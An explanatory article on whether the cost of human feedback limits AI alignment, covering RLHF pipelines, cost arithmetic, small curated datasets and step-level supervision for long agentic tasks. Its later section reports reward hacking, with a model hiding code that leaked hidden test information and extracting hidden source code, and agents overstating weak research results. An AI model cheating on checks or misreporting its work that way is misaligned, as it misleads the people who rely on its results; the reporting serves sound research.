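# Do small curated datasets keep the cost of human feedback from limiting AI alignment?

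## What human feedback is used for and when its cost is binding

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a very large body of text, but that text alone does not make them do what a user asks. AI alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend, for instance by following instructions and avoiding harm. It depends on human feedback, which is any human judgment or example that developers use to train or check a model. This includes answers people write for the model to copy, choices between two answers, scores, lists of criteria and corrections.

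Researchers disagree about whether the cost of human feedback limits AI alignment. Some hold that a small curated dataset is enough, meaning one whose examples people have chosen or written for quality and variety. They argue that AI tools can shorten the remaining reviews and that developers need experts only for rare hard cases. Others hold that the long, specialised tasks AI systems now take on need more hours of judgment each, from people who are harder to find. Both positions rest on claims about where in the training process people give feedback and how much an hour of their judgment contributes.

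### From a pretrained model to an aligned one

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of documents. For example, Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The documents are unlabeled, so this stage needs almost no human feedback.

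The result is a model that continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

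That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a response to imitate. For longer work, a demonstration can be a whole worked task. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment, and the response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date. The model learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but on text that someone has selected. People write the responses and often the prompts too.

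InstructGPT, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that they hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and assembled a demonstration set of about 13,000 training prompts. The prompts came from the contractors and from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model.

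The contractors also made preference comparisons, which identify the better of two model outputs. To save time, OpenAI asked them to rank four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking four outputs gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, although comparisons from the same ranking provide much of the same information. This dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would score an output. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. Training sets these numbers so that the gap between two of them matches the odds of a human preference:

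P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this step and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses instead of contractors. A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model can learn to score well without giving the kind of responses the score is meant to reward, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's team limited this risk by penalising the model for drifting too far from its supervised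 version.

People also evaluate the trained model. OpenAI's contractors compared the finished models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and they preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers also repeat the sequence in production. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep revising the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models, which makes human feedback an ongoing expense.

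Newer recipes use people at different stages. Many include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). People may still supply the problems and solutions, but nobody has to judge each response. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work of this kind. Lambert writes that text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, but that leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models can do much of the scoring, but people still have to write the benchmarks and settle the correct answers.

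### The forms a judgment can take

Preference comparisons take annotators little effort. Interfaces often let annotators record how strong their preference is, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training, so slight and strong preferences count the same. A score on a scale, say from 1 to 7, keeps that information, but one annotator's 5 may be another's 6.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure ancient artifacts. Its ten items include whether the response names exactly five, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the writing is well organised. A rubric score combines the judgments on each item, sometimes with weights. People can both write the rubric and apply it. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on instruction following, experts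 wrote the rubrics, and annotators marked each criterion as met or not met and gave a justification.

A step-level judgment rates one step of a longer piece of work. In mathematical reasoning, the usual labels are −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one. This kind of feedback is called process supervision, while outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only. A 20-step solution requires one outcome judgment or up to 20 step-level judgments.

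The form of feedback affects how long it takes to collect. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge outputs for the same 30 legal tasks both by rubric and by comparison, collecting 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preference comparisons. The comparisons took less than half as long as the rubric scoring. They also came closer to the intended order of quality, which the researchers had set by prompting a model to produce work at three levels. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The result comes from a single profession and depends on the rubrics supplied and on how the researchers constructed the quality levels. A rubric may also serve for many later outputs, whereas a preference is hard to break down into criteria that someone can audit or apply again.

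### What a set of judgments costs

The direct cost of a body of feedback is a product of four numbers:

C = N × k × t × w

N is the number of items that people judge, k is the number of judgments per item, t is the hours per judgment, and w is the price the developer pays for an hour of work. If people write demonstrations, t is the writing time. The time t must be for the same unit that is being counted. In the InstructGPT project, one ranking task produced between six and 36 comparisons, so t is much smaller when counting comparisons than when counting tasks.

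Developers set k above one when they want several opinions on the same output, which they then have to combine, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes. There is reason to want several, since Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But on a fixed budget, more opinions on each item mean fewer items. Studies of evaluation, rather than training, reach different conclusions about the better split. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favours more responses per item. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the better split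 depended on the metric. With 1,000 items, one common error measure needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgments in total, before the difference between two models became statistically significant.

Wages vary at least as much. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125. These are estimated values, since much of the work was unpaid. At those rates, the dataset took about $48,500 of attorney time, or roughly $16 per judgment. For general preference data, Lambert puts the cost of a human judgment at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI model's judgment at less than a cent.

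The identity leaves some things out, so C is closer to a lower bound than to the full cost. Developers also pay to screen annotators, write instructions and draft rubrics, and these costs barely change with N. They discard part of what they buy, especially from the early batches of a contract. They may also have to wait, because according to Lambert, buyers must reserve people for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

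Two invented budgets, one for comparisons of chat answers and one for judgments of agent runs, show how the four numbers interact. An agentic task, such as changing a codebase or running a study, is one that a model carries out over many steps with tools. An agent run is the full record of one attempt at such a task.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Chat comparisons | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
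| Items, N | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Judgments per item, k | 1 | 1 |
| Time per judgment, t | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Hourly price, w | $30 | $150 |
| Total hours | about 4,170 | 5,000 |
| Cost per judgment | $2.50 | $750 |
| Total cost, C | $125,000 | $750,000 |

Each agent judgment takes 60 times as long and costs five times as much per hour, so it is 300 times as expensive. The total cost is therefore six times as high, even with one-fiftieth as many judgments. The total hours are similar, so most of the difference in total cost comes from the higher wage. If the developer had kept to $125,000, it could have paid for 166 judged runs.

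The five hours are an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. A reviewer who checks only whether the final code passes its tests may need minutes, and one who reads every step of a long run may need more than a day. Task length also matters. Researchers describe it with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons have been growing, and researchers disagree about how much t must grow with them.

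### When a cost is binding

The cost of human feedback is binding when spending a little more on feedback would improve the model more than spending the same sum on anything else, such as computing or engineers. Economists call the gain from the next dollar spent its marginal return. If the marginal returns are equal, the developer has split its money as well as it can, and any limit comes from the total budget.

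*Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies the narrower question of how to split a fixed annotation budget between demonstrations and comparisons. It covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, treats engineering costs as equal for both methods and leaves the trade-off with computing to later work. Its results can therefore help a developer divide a feedback budget, but not judge whether the budget is too small.

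The cost of human feedback may be high without being binding, because returns usually fall as spending rises. Lambert reports that about one million prompts are enough for supervised fine-tuning to prepare a model well for the later stages, and that beyond this "returns diminish quickly". If a developer paid people to write all those responses, the total cost would be enormous, but another thousand responses would add little.

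The opposite case is just as possible. Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer buys 200 hours from structural engineers at $150 an hour, for $30,000, and its model still makes a mistake in load calculations that only such engineers notice. If another $30,000 of their time would fix the mistake and no amount of computing would, the cost of feedback is binding, even if it is a small share of the total. If the engineers are also fully booked, the listed wage understates the cost, because the developer would have to offer more or wait.

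Neither total in the table is enough to tell which case applies. Lambert estimates that a single experiment in current research on large-scale reinforcement learning takes 10,000 to 100,000 hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $20,000 to $200,000, so the $750,000 for agent runs would pay for about four to 37 such experiments. Whether the cost of feedback binds depends on whether feedback or experiments would improve the model more for the same money. Likewise, a $750 agent judgment is the better buy if it improves the model more than 300 chat comparisons at the same total price.

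The answer also depends on what counts as improvement. A developer that measures Q by how often users prefer its chat answers may find that more feedback adds almost nothing, while one that measures Q by how reliably the same model completes day-long tasks may find that it adds a lot. The marginal return on paying a person is close to zero when an AI judge at under a cent teaches the model as much, but an expert is still worth paying for when the AI judge would miss what the expert catches.

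## The case that human feedback costs need not bind

Judging one agent run can cost $750 without limiting alignment, as long as developers need few such judgments or can find a cheaper way to make them. Researchers who expect this make three claims, each about how to lower a different factor in the cost, C = N × k × t × w.

### Three ways to lower the cost

If a few examples are enough, N, the number of items people judge or write, can be smaller. The reasoning is that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge and skill it needs, so feedback only has to show it which behaviour people want. Once a varied set of good examples has done that, further examples are mostly redundant.

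If AI help shortens each review, it lowers t. In AI-assisted review, a person judges an output using a model's critique, summary or flags. The hope is that the reviewer can go straight to the doubtful passages instead of searching the whole output.

The claim that developers can keep experts for hard cases lowers the number of items that cost the highest wage. The simple formula has only one wage, so it needs another term:

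C = N × k × [s × t × w + (1 − s) × c]

Here s is the share of items that go to an expert, t and w are the expert's hours and hourly price, and c is the cost of judging any other item. If an AI judge or a general annotator can handle the other items for almost nothing, the cost falls nearly in proportion to s. Developers also need a way to find the items that should go to an expert. One way is active selection, which picks items for people to judge based on how much each judgment is likely to teach the model.

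Each claim can hold without the others. A medical model might need only 200 worked cases, but if each takes a specialist a full day to write, N is small while t and w stay high. A developer that needs half a million chat comparisons may find that AI help halves the time for each one, but it still needs all of them. A content filter might need a huge number of ordinary labels, with only a few per cent of items ambiguous enough to need a lawyer. Proof that a thousand examples are enough would therefore not establish how long each takes to write or who has to write it.

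### From Atari clips to a thousand examples

The argument started in reinforcement learning, where an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn a video game from scratch, and paying a person to score all of it would be far too expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge only a small share of the agent's behavior. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward model to the answers and used it to score everything else the agent did.

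People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback drove better than one trained on the game's score, but the Qbert agent never learned to beat the first level.

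Christiano and colleagues also worked out what this cost. A day of training on a rented machine cost about $25, and the roughly 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because computing cost about as much as the labels, they concluded that further savings on human feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. Even free labels would have cut the $61 total by only 59%. But this conclusion depends on the wage, since five hours from an expert at $150 an hour would have cost $750, or 30 times as much as the computing.

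In the same experiments, the team tried an early form of active selection. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. The amount of feedback was small, but people had to keep giving it as the agent changed. When the team collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally endlessly.

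Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues made the cost argument for language models, writing that "the cost of increasing model alignment is modest relative to pretraining". They measured this cost in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together the two alignment stages used about 1.8% as much computing as pretraining.

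Those figures leave out labour, although Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. The labour was modest partly because the 40 or so contractors worked on small tasks. On the prompts that contractors wrote, the average demonstration was 38 tokens long, and the team often built several training items from one instruction. To save money, it usually had only one contractor judge each comparison (k = 1).

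Ouyang and colleagues also gave a reason why N could stay small. Paying people to supervise a model on every task it performs would be prohibitively expensive, so the model has to apply what it learns from some tasks to others. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although over 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it was about code. They presented this as promising but did not measure it systematically.

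The cost could have been binding even though it was a small share of the budget. OpenAI argued in the same passage that spending more on alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for its customers' tasks. If so, the cost of alignment was binding, though extra money for alignment could have gone to computing as well as to labels. The InstructGPT figures support the narrower point that a developer that could afford to pretrain GPT-3 could easily have afforded much more human feedback of this kind.

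OpenAI explained the low cost by saying that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which states that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and alignment mostly selects the format and style of its answers. They tested it by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 demonstrations. They called writing varied prompts and good answers "laborious", so their case for a small N does not depend on a small t.

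A series of "less is more" papers followed. LIMO applied the approach to mathematical reasoning with 817 examples, and LIMI applied it to agentic tasks with 78.

### Who makes the claims now

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest current claim about dataset size. It proposes an "Agency Efficiency Principle", which holds that the ability to act autonomously comes from carefully curating demonstrations rather than from large amounts of data.

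Researchers connected with Anthropic make a more cautious case. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study tasks that a program cannot check and only a few people can judge well. They train a model against a reward model that stands in for the expert. When the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, training stops, the expert writes detailed feedback on new outputs, and the researchers use it to update the reward model. In another version, they update the reward model at regular intervals without waiting for signs of exploitation.

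Ye and Benton tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for alignment experiments. They compared the results with the improvement each model made when it trained directly on the expert's scores. When they fine-tuned the reward model on the expert's written feedback, Haiku 4.5 matched that improvement with a tenth as many expert judgments. Qwen3-8B made about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer judgments, but needed a third as many as direct training to make all of it. Updating only the reward model's instructions worked much less well. For Haiku 4.5, it gave about 35% of the improvement, no better than training against the original reward model.

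The tenfold saving is large, but training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments, so a tenth would still be about 10,000. The experiment plans are about 1,000 words long. If a human expert needed half an hour for each and charged $150 an hour, 10,000 judgments would cost $750,000. Ye and Benton used a stronger Claude model as the expert in both tasks, so they measured how many judgments the method needs from a model, but not how much time people would take or how consistent they would be.

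This work counts judgments, not minutes, so it can't show whether AI help shortens a review. Other recent proposals give whole items to a model, which saves human judgments but doesn't make the remaining ones faster. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses a classifier to decide, before anyone answers a question, whether it should go to an AI assistant or a person. The classifier is instructed to choose the AI by default and send people only the small set of questions on which they clearly do better. These people have internet access but no special expertise, so a person's advantage over an AI judge does not always come from expert knowledge. The direct test of whether AI help saves time is to have people review the same outputs with and without a model's critique.

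More researchers now argue that experts can concentrate on hard cases. Krause and Chang, who work on detecting unsafe advertisements at Google, write in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) that domain experts can "focus more efficiently on the most challenging examples". *RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar division of labour for preference data. A general-purpose model first labels everything, then a reward model's scores help to identify the items that are difficult for the general-purpose model, and people label only those items.

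*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes that experts put their effort into a codebook of written instructions for AI annotators. Correcting a label fixes only one item, but a better instruction can improve many later labels, and people can inspect it later. How much effort this saves depends on how much of the experts' judgment the instructions can capture. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind choose which answers to compare by how much they expect to learn from each comparison. In tests with simulated human choices, they report needing less than a tenth as many comparisons.

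Ye and Benton found that selecting outputs for the expert to judge produced no better a reward model than random selection, whether they chose the outputs on which the reward model's scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. They tested this only with the version of their method that changes the reward model's instructions. Still, their tenfold saving came from fine-tuning on outputs for every training prompt, without searching for hard cases, so a developer can need fewer expert judgments even if it cannot tell which ones matter most.

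Lambert writes that many new teams working on RLHF use AI feedback or existing reward models because human data is expensive and difficult to collect. These teams may not need human data, or they may be accepting worse models because of the cost. Only a comparison of the finished models would show which is true.

### A twentyfold saving on the agent budget

Suppose that, in the invented $750,000 budget for agent runs, an expert judges only one run in ten and AI help halves the five hours each judgment takes. The expert then spends 2.5 hours on each of 100 runs, which costs $37,500 at $150 an hour.

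| Illustration (invented figures) | Runs an expert judges | Hours per run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No savings | 1,000 | 5 | $750,000 |
| AI help halves the time | 1,000 | 2.5 | $375,000 |
| One run in ten goes to an expert | 100 | 5 | $75,000 |
| Both | 100 | 2.5 | $37,500 |

The two savings multiply, so a tenfold and a twofold reduction together cut the cost twentyfold. The starting figure already depends on few examples being enough, since it covers only 1,000 judged runs. If the model needed 10,000 runs, the cost after both savings would be $375,000.

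The calculation also leaves out the cost of the other 900 runs. If a general annotator spent half an hour on each at $30 an hour, they would add $13,500, and the saving would be about fifteenfold. The expert's time matters more, because hard runs may take longer than average and a model's critique may help least with them. If the 100 hard runs took ten hours each and AI help saved no time, the expert would cost $150,000 and the saving would be only fivefold.

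For the twentyfold saving to be real, five things have to be true:

- **A small dataset has to teach more than style.** If a thousand examples mostly teach a model to sound like a good assistant, they will not fix its errors of substance.
- **The result has to carry over to long agentic tasks.** An agent that works for hours can go wrong in ways that a short answer cannot, and a small set of examples may not cover them.
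- **AI help has to save time without making judgments worse.** A reviewer who checks only what a critique mentions may miss the flaws it leaves out.
- **Developers have to be able to find the hard cases.** If an AI judge wrongly treats a bad run as an easy one and approves it, no expert will see it.
- **Developers have to keep the savings.** After both reductions, the average cost per run is $37.50, so the original $750,000 would pay for feedback on 20,000 runs. If that much feedback still improves the model, a developer has good reason to buy it, and total spending may not fall at all.

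## The case that long agentic tasks make feedback costs bind

The twentyfold saving on the agent budget comes only once, but developers keep giving AI agents longer tasks. Some researchers therefore think the cost of feedback will limit alignment. They point out that longer tasks take more hours to review and need reviewers who are harder to find, and that a pass or fail at the end gives the model little information about what went wrong. A model can also pass without doing the work, so someone still has to read through what it did.

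### How long it takes to judge long work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts in the same occupations compare a model's work with a human's in blind tests. On the 220 publicly released tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do the task, which costs $361 at median wages, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which costs $86. The completion times are the professionals' own estimates. The review times come from monitoring software and cover each expert's first look at a question, so repeat judgments may be quicker.

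Review time limits how much a model can save. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. The expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − p) × H

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but experts preferred its version only 39% of the time. If that is the chance that its version is good enough, and the professional redoes the task when it isn't, then the model's work, the review and the expected redoing take about 360 minutes in total. The professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Even if GPT-5's version were always good enough, review time would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

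Larger tasks take much longer to grade. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, which takes an expert at least several days. Grading one attempt took an expert tens of hours. The team first had to spend several weeks per paper writing a rubric with one of the paper's original authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria, or about 416 per paper.

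One such judgment would cost $3,000, assuming it takes an expert 20 hours at $150 an hour. The attempt costs about $400 in model fees for an agent built on OpenAI's o1, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The human judgment would therefore cost more than seven times as much as the attempt. Starace and colleagues replaced the expert with a model judge that costs about $66 per attempt, because they considered human grading impractical at scale.

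Very few people can judge the results of original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors, who had already spent months on those questions, grade the results. The team could study only two papers because such grading takes days of work by experts on the exact question.

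These times are for judging finished work. To find out how an agent produced it, a reviewer has to read the run. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs by search agents averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, or more than three hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The annotators had help from a model that first marked the suspicious passages. *Failure as a Process* (2026) also used a model to draft labels for 1,794 coding runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total, because purely manual labelling would have been too expensive.

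### What a pass or fail can teach

A pass/fail label carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If p is the share of runs that pass, the average information in a label is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass/fail label gives one bit of information when half the runs pass. When only one run in ten passes, it gives 0.47 bits on average, because the developer already expects most runs to fail. The amount depends only on the pass rate, so a label on a week of work gives no more information than a label on a minute of work with the same pass rate.

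Suppose that a run of 500 steps failed because of one faulty step. If each step is equally likely to be the faulty one, identifying it takes log₂ 500, or about nine, bits of information. The label "fail" leaves all 500 steps as candidates. Nine more pass/fail labels could identify the faulty step, but only if each new run tested half of the remaining candidates. Ordinary runs differ in hundreds of ways at once, so in practice finding the step takes many more labels.

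Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. After each run, the training algorithm adjusts the probability of the steps the model took, and with outcome supervision it can use only the final result. A simple algorithm responds to the failed run by making all 500 steps less likely, including the 499 sound ones. Sound steps also occur in successful runs, which make them more likely again, so these wrong adjustments average out over enough runs, but more slowly when runs are longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-horizon agents, describes outcome-only supervision as becoming sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

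Process supervision addresses the problem by having the reviewer mark where the run went wrong. This may take little extra time. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that when nobody can easily check the final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. A reviewer who spends five hours reading a 500-step run could therefore give about nine bits of feedback by marking the first mistake, instead of one bit by judging the run correct or incorrect.

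The argument is weaker when a program can check the outcome. A developer can then collect a million pass/fail labels without paying anyone to judge, and even at one bit per run, that is a lot of information. Human time becomes the limit on tasks where a person must judge the outcome as well.

### Step labels in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics, where people can judge whether a step is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained models on grade-school word problems. Some models learned only from whether the final answer was correct. Others learned from worked solutions that people had written, or from annotators' marks showing the first major mistake in a model's solution.

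Outcome and process supervision gave similar final-answer error rates (23.5% and 22.3% without reward models), and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained a wrong reasoning step under the best method that trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% under the best process-based method. These estimates are rough. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to flag an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

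Reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels themselves. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model cut the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. This training solved much of the credit assignment problem without step labels, but the solutions that annotators labelled averaged only about six steps.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and with far more human feedback. Their annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The team trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many solutions from the same model. The solutions picked by the step-trained reward model were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics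 exams, they were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for those picked by the reward model trained on final answers.

The two training sets differed in size and selection, so this comparison was confounded. The team ran a controlled version on smaller models, using its best reward model in place of the annotators because human labels would have cost too much. Process supervision did better at every dataset size.

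Lightman and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier tie. In their data, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision performed about equally well, and process supervision did better as the labels accumulated. This supports the view that feedback costs can bind, since more human labels kept improving the reward model well beyond the 9,856 that DeepMind had collected. Those labels also took human labour, because every step label in the main experiment came from a person, while a program could check the final answers automatically.

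### Step-level feedback for agents

An agent that opens the wrong file may be exploring, or it may be starting down a path that ruins the run. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not as clear-cut as it is in mathematics, and that researchers have had to estimate it from the eventual outcome.

People often disagree about which step caused an agent run to fail. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science graduate students look for the root cause of failure in agent runs that averaged 156 steps. The paper defines the root cause as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. In one run, a travel-planning agent read nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. The agent later checked the budget and corrected a different error, but left the lodging price wrong.

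Pairs of annotators who labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the two choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then had to settle the disagreements, which added to the cost.

Annotator disagreement lowers the nine-bit figure. If annotators err independently and never make the same mistake, 40.3% agreement means that each is right about 63% of the time. A label that reliable on a 500-step run carries a little under five bits. That is still several times more than a pass/fail label carries, but a developer that wants the full nine bits has to pay for more than one annotation per run.

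Other studies found higher agreement, measured by kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators started from a failing test and traced the error back through the run, reaching a kappa of 0.73 on the critical step. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* reached 0.78 to 0.94 on different labels, but they worked from the same model-written draft, which could have raised their agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three people inspected each step for errors, kappa was 0.538. Coding tasks seem easier to label when a failing test gives the reviewer a place to start.

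Developers have also looked for step-level signals that need no human labels. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a model scores each turn based on what happened next, and training adds that score to the reward for the final outcome. The paper also reports that an earlier system, RLAnything, used this kind of reward to beat outcome-only training on coding, text games and graphical interface tasks. *AttnSR* (2026) estimates which steps mattered for the final response without a separate judge, using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text influences the next. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, this cut the agent's interactions with the environment by 29.9%.

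Gains of this kind depend on how developers design the step reward. In *ViStep-RL* (2026), a small visual agent completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks when researchers rewarded each new bit of progress, and 23.8% without that reward. It completed only 22.6% when they rewarded its current level of progress at every step, which meant rewarding it again for work it had already done.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that training directly against a reward model that scores each step can also lead to reward hacking. For this reason, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes checking each step with fixed programs, though these can cover only what a developer can write as a rule. Automatic judges also have trouble finding errors in long runs. The best method Zhang and colleagues tested identified the correct root-cause step in 24.1% of runs when it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

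These results weaken the claim that developers must pay people to label steps. Automatic step rewards have improved agents without human step labels, even though the automatic judges are often wrong. But the evidence comes mostly from tasks where a program can score the final outcome, so it does not show that these methods would work where an expert has to judge the outcome.

### Passing the check without doing the work

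Checking only the result encourages reward hacking, because an agent that gets around a test earns the same reward as one that solves the task. Reward hacking is more likely on long tasks, because honest success is rarer and the agent has more opportunities to find a shortcut.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR (2026) found more cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow, than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

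METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on how it counts these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust, and it notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Still, the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the only difference between them is how runs that a simple check would have passed are treated. A developer that accepted those runs as passes in training would be rewarding the model for cheating.

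Some cheating takes little human time to catch. In *PaperBench*, agents could browse the web but could not use the original authors' code. A simple program searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and passed any matches to a person. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way. The rule was easy to write because the team knew in advance what a violation would look like, whereas METR's examples are harder to anticipate.

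Work can also pass a shallow check without any cheating. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to graphics processors. The agents completed all of the engineering without help, so both projects would have passed a check on whether the experiments ran. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

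The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. With only two papers, the study can't show how often agents fail in this way. It also contains evidence against the need for expert feedback. The agents asked AI tools to review their drafts over dozens of rounds. The AI reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. In these two cases, the AI reviews reached the same verdict as the experts, but the agents failed to act on it.

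### How long a twentyfold saving lasts

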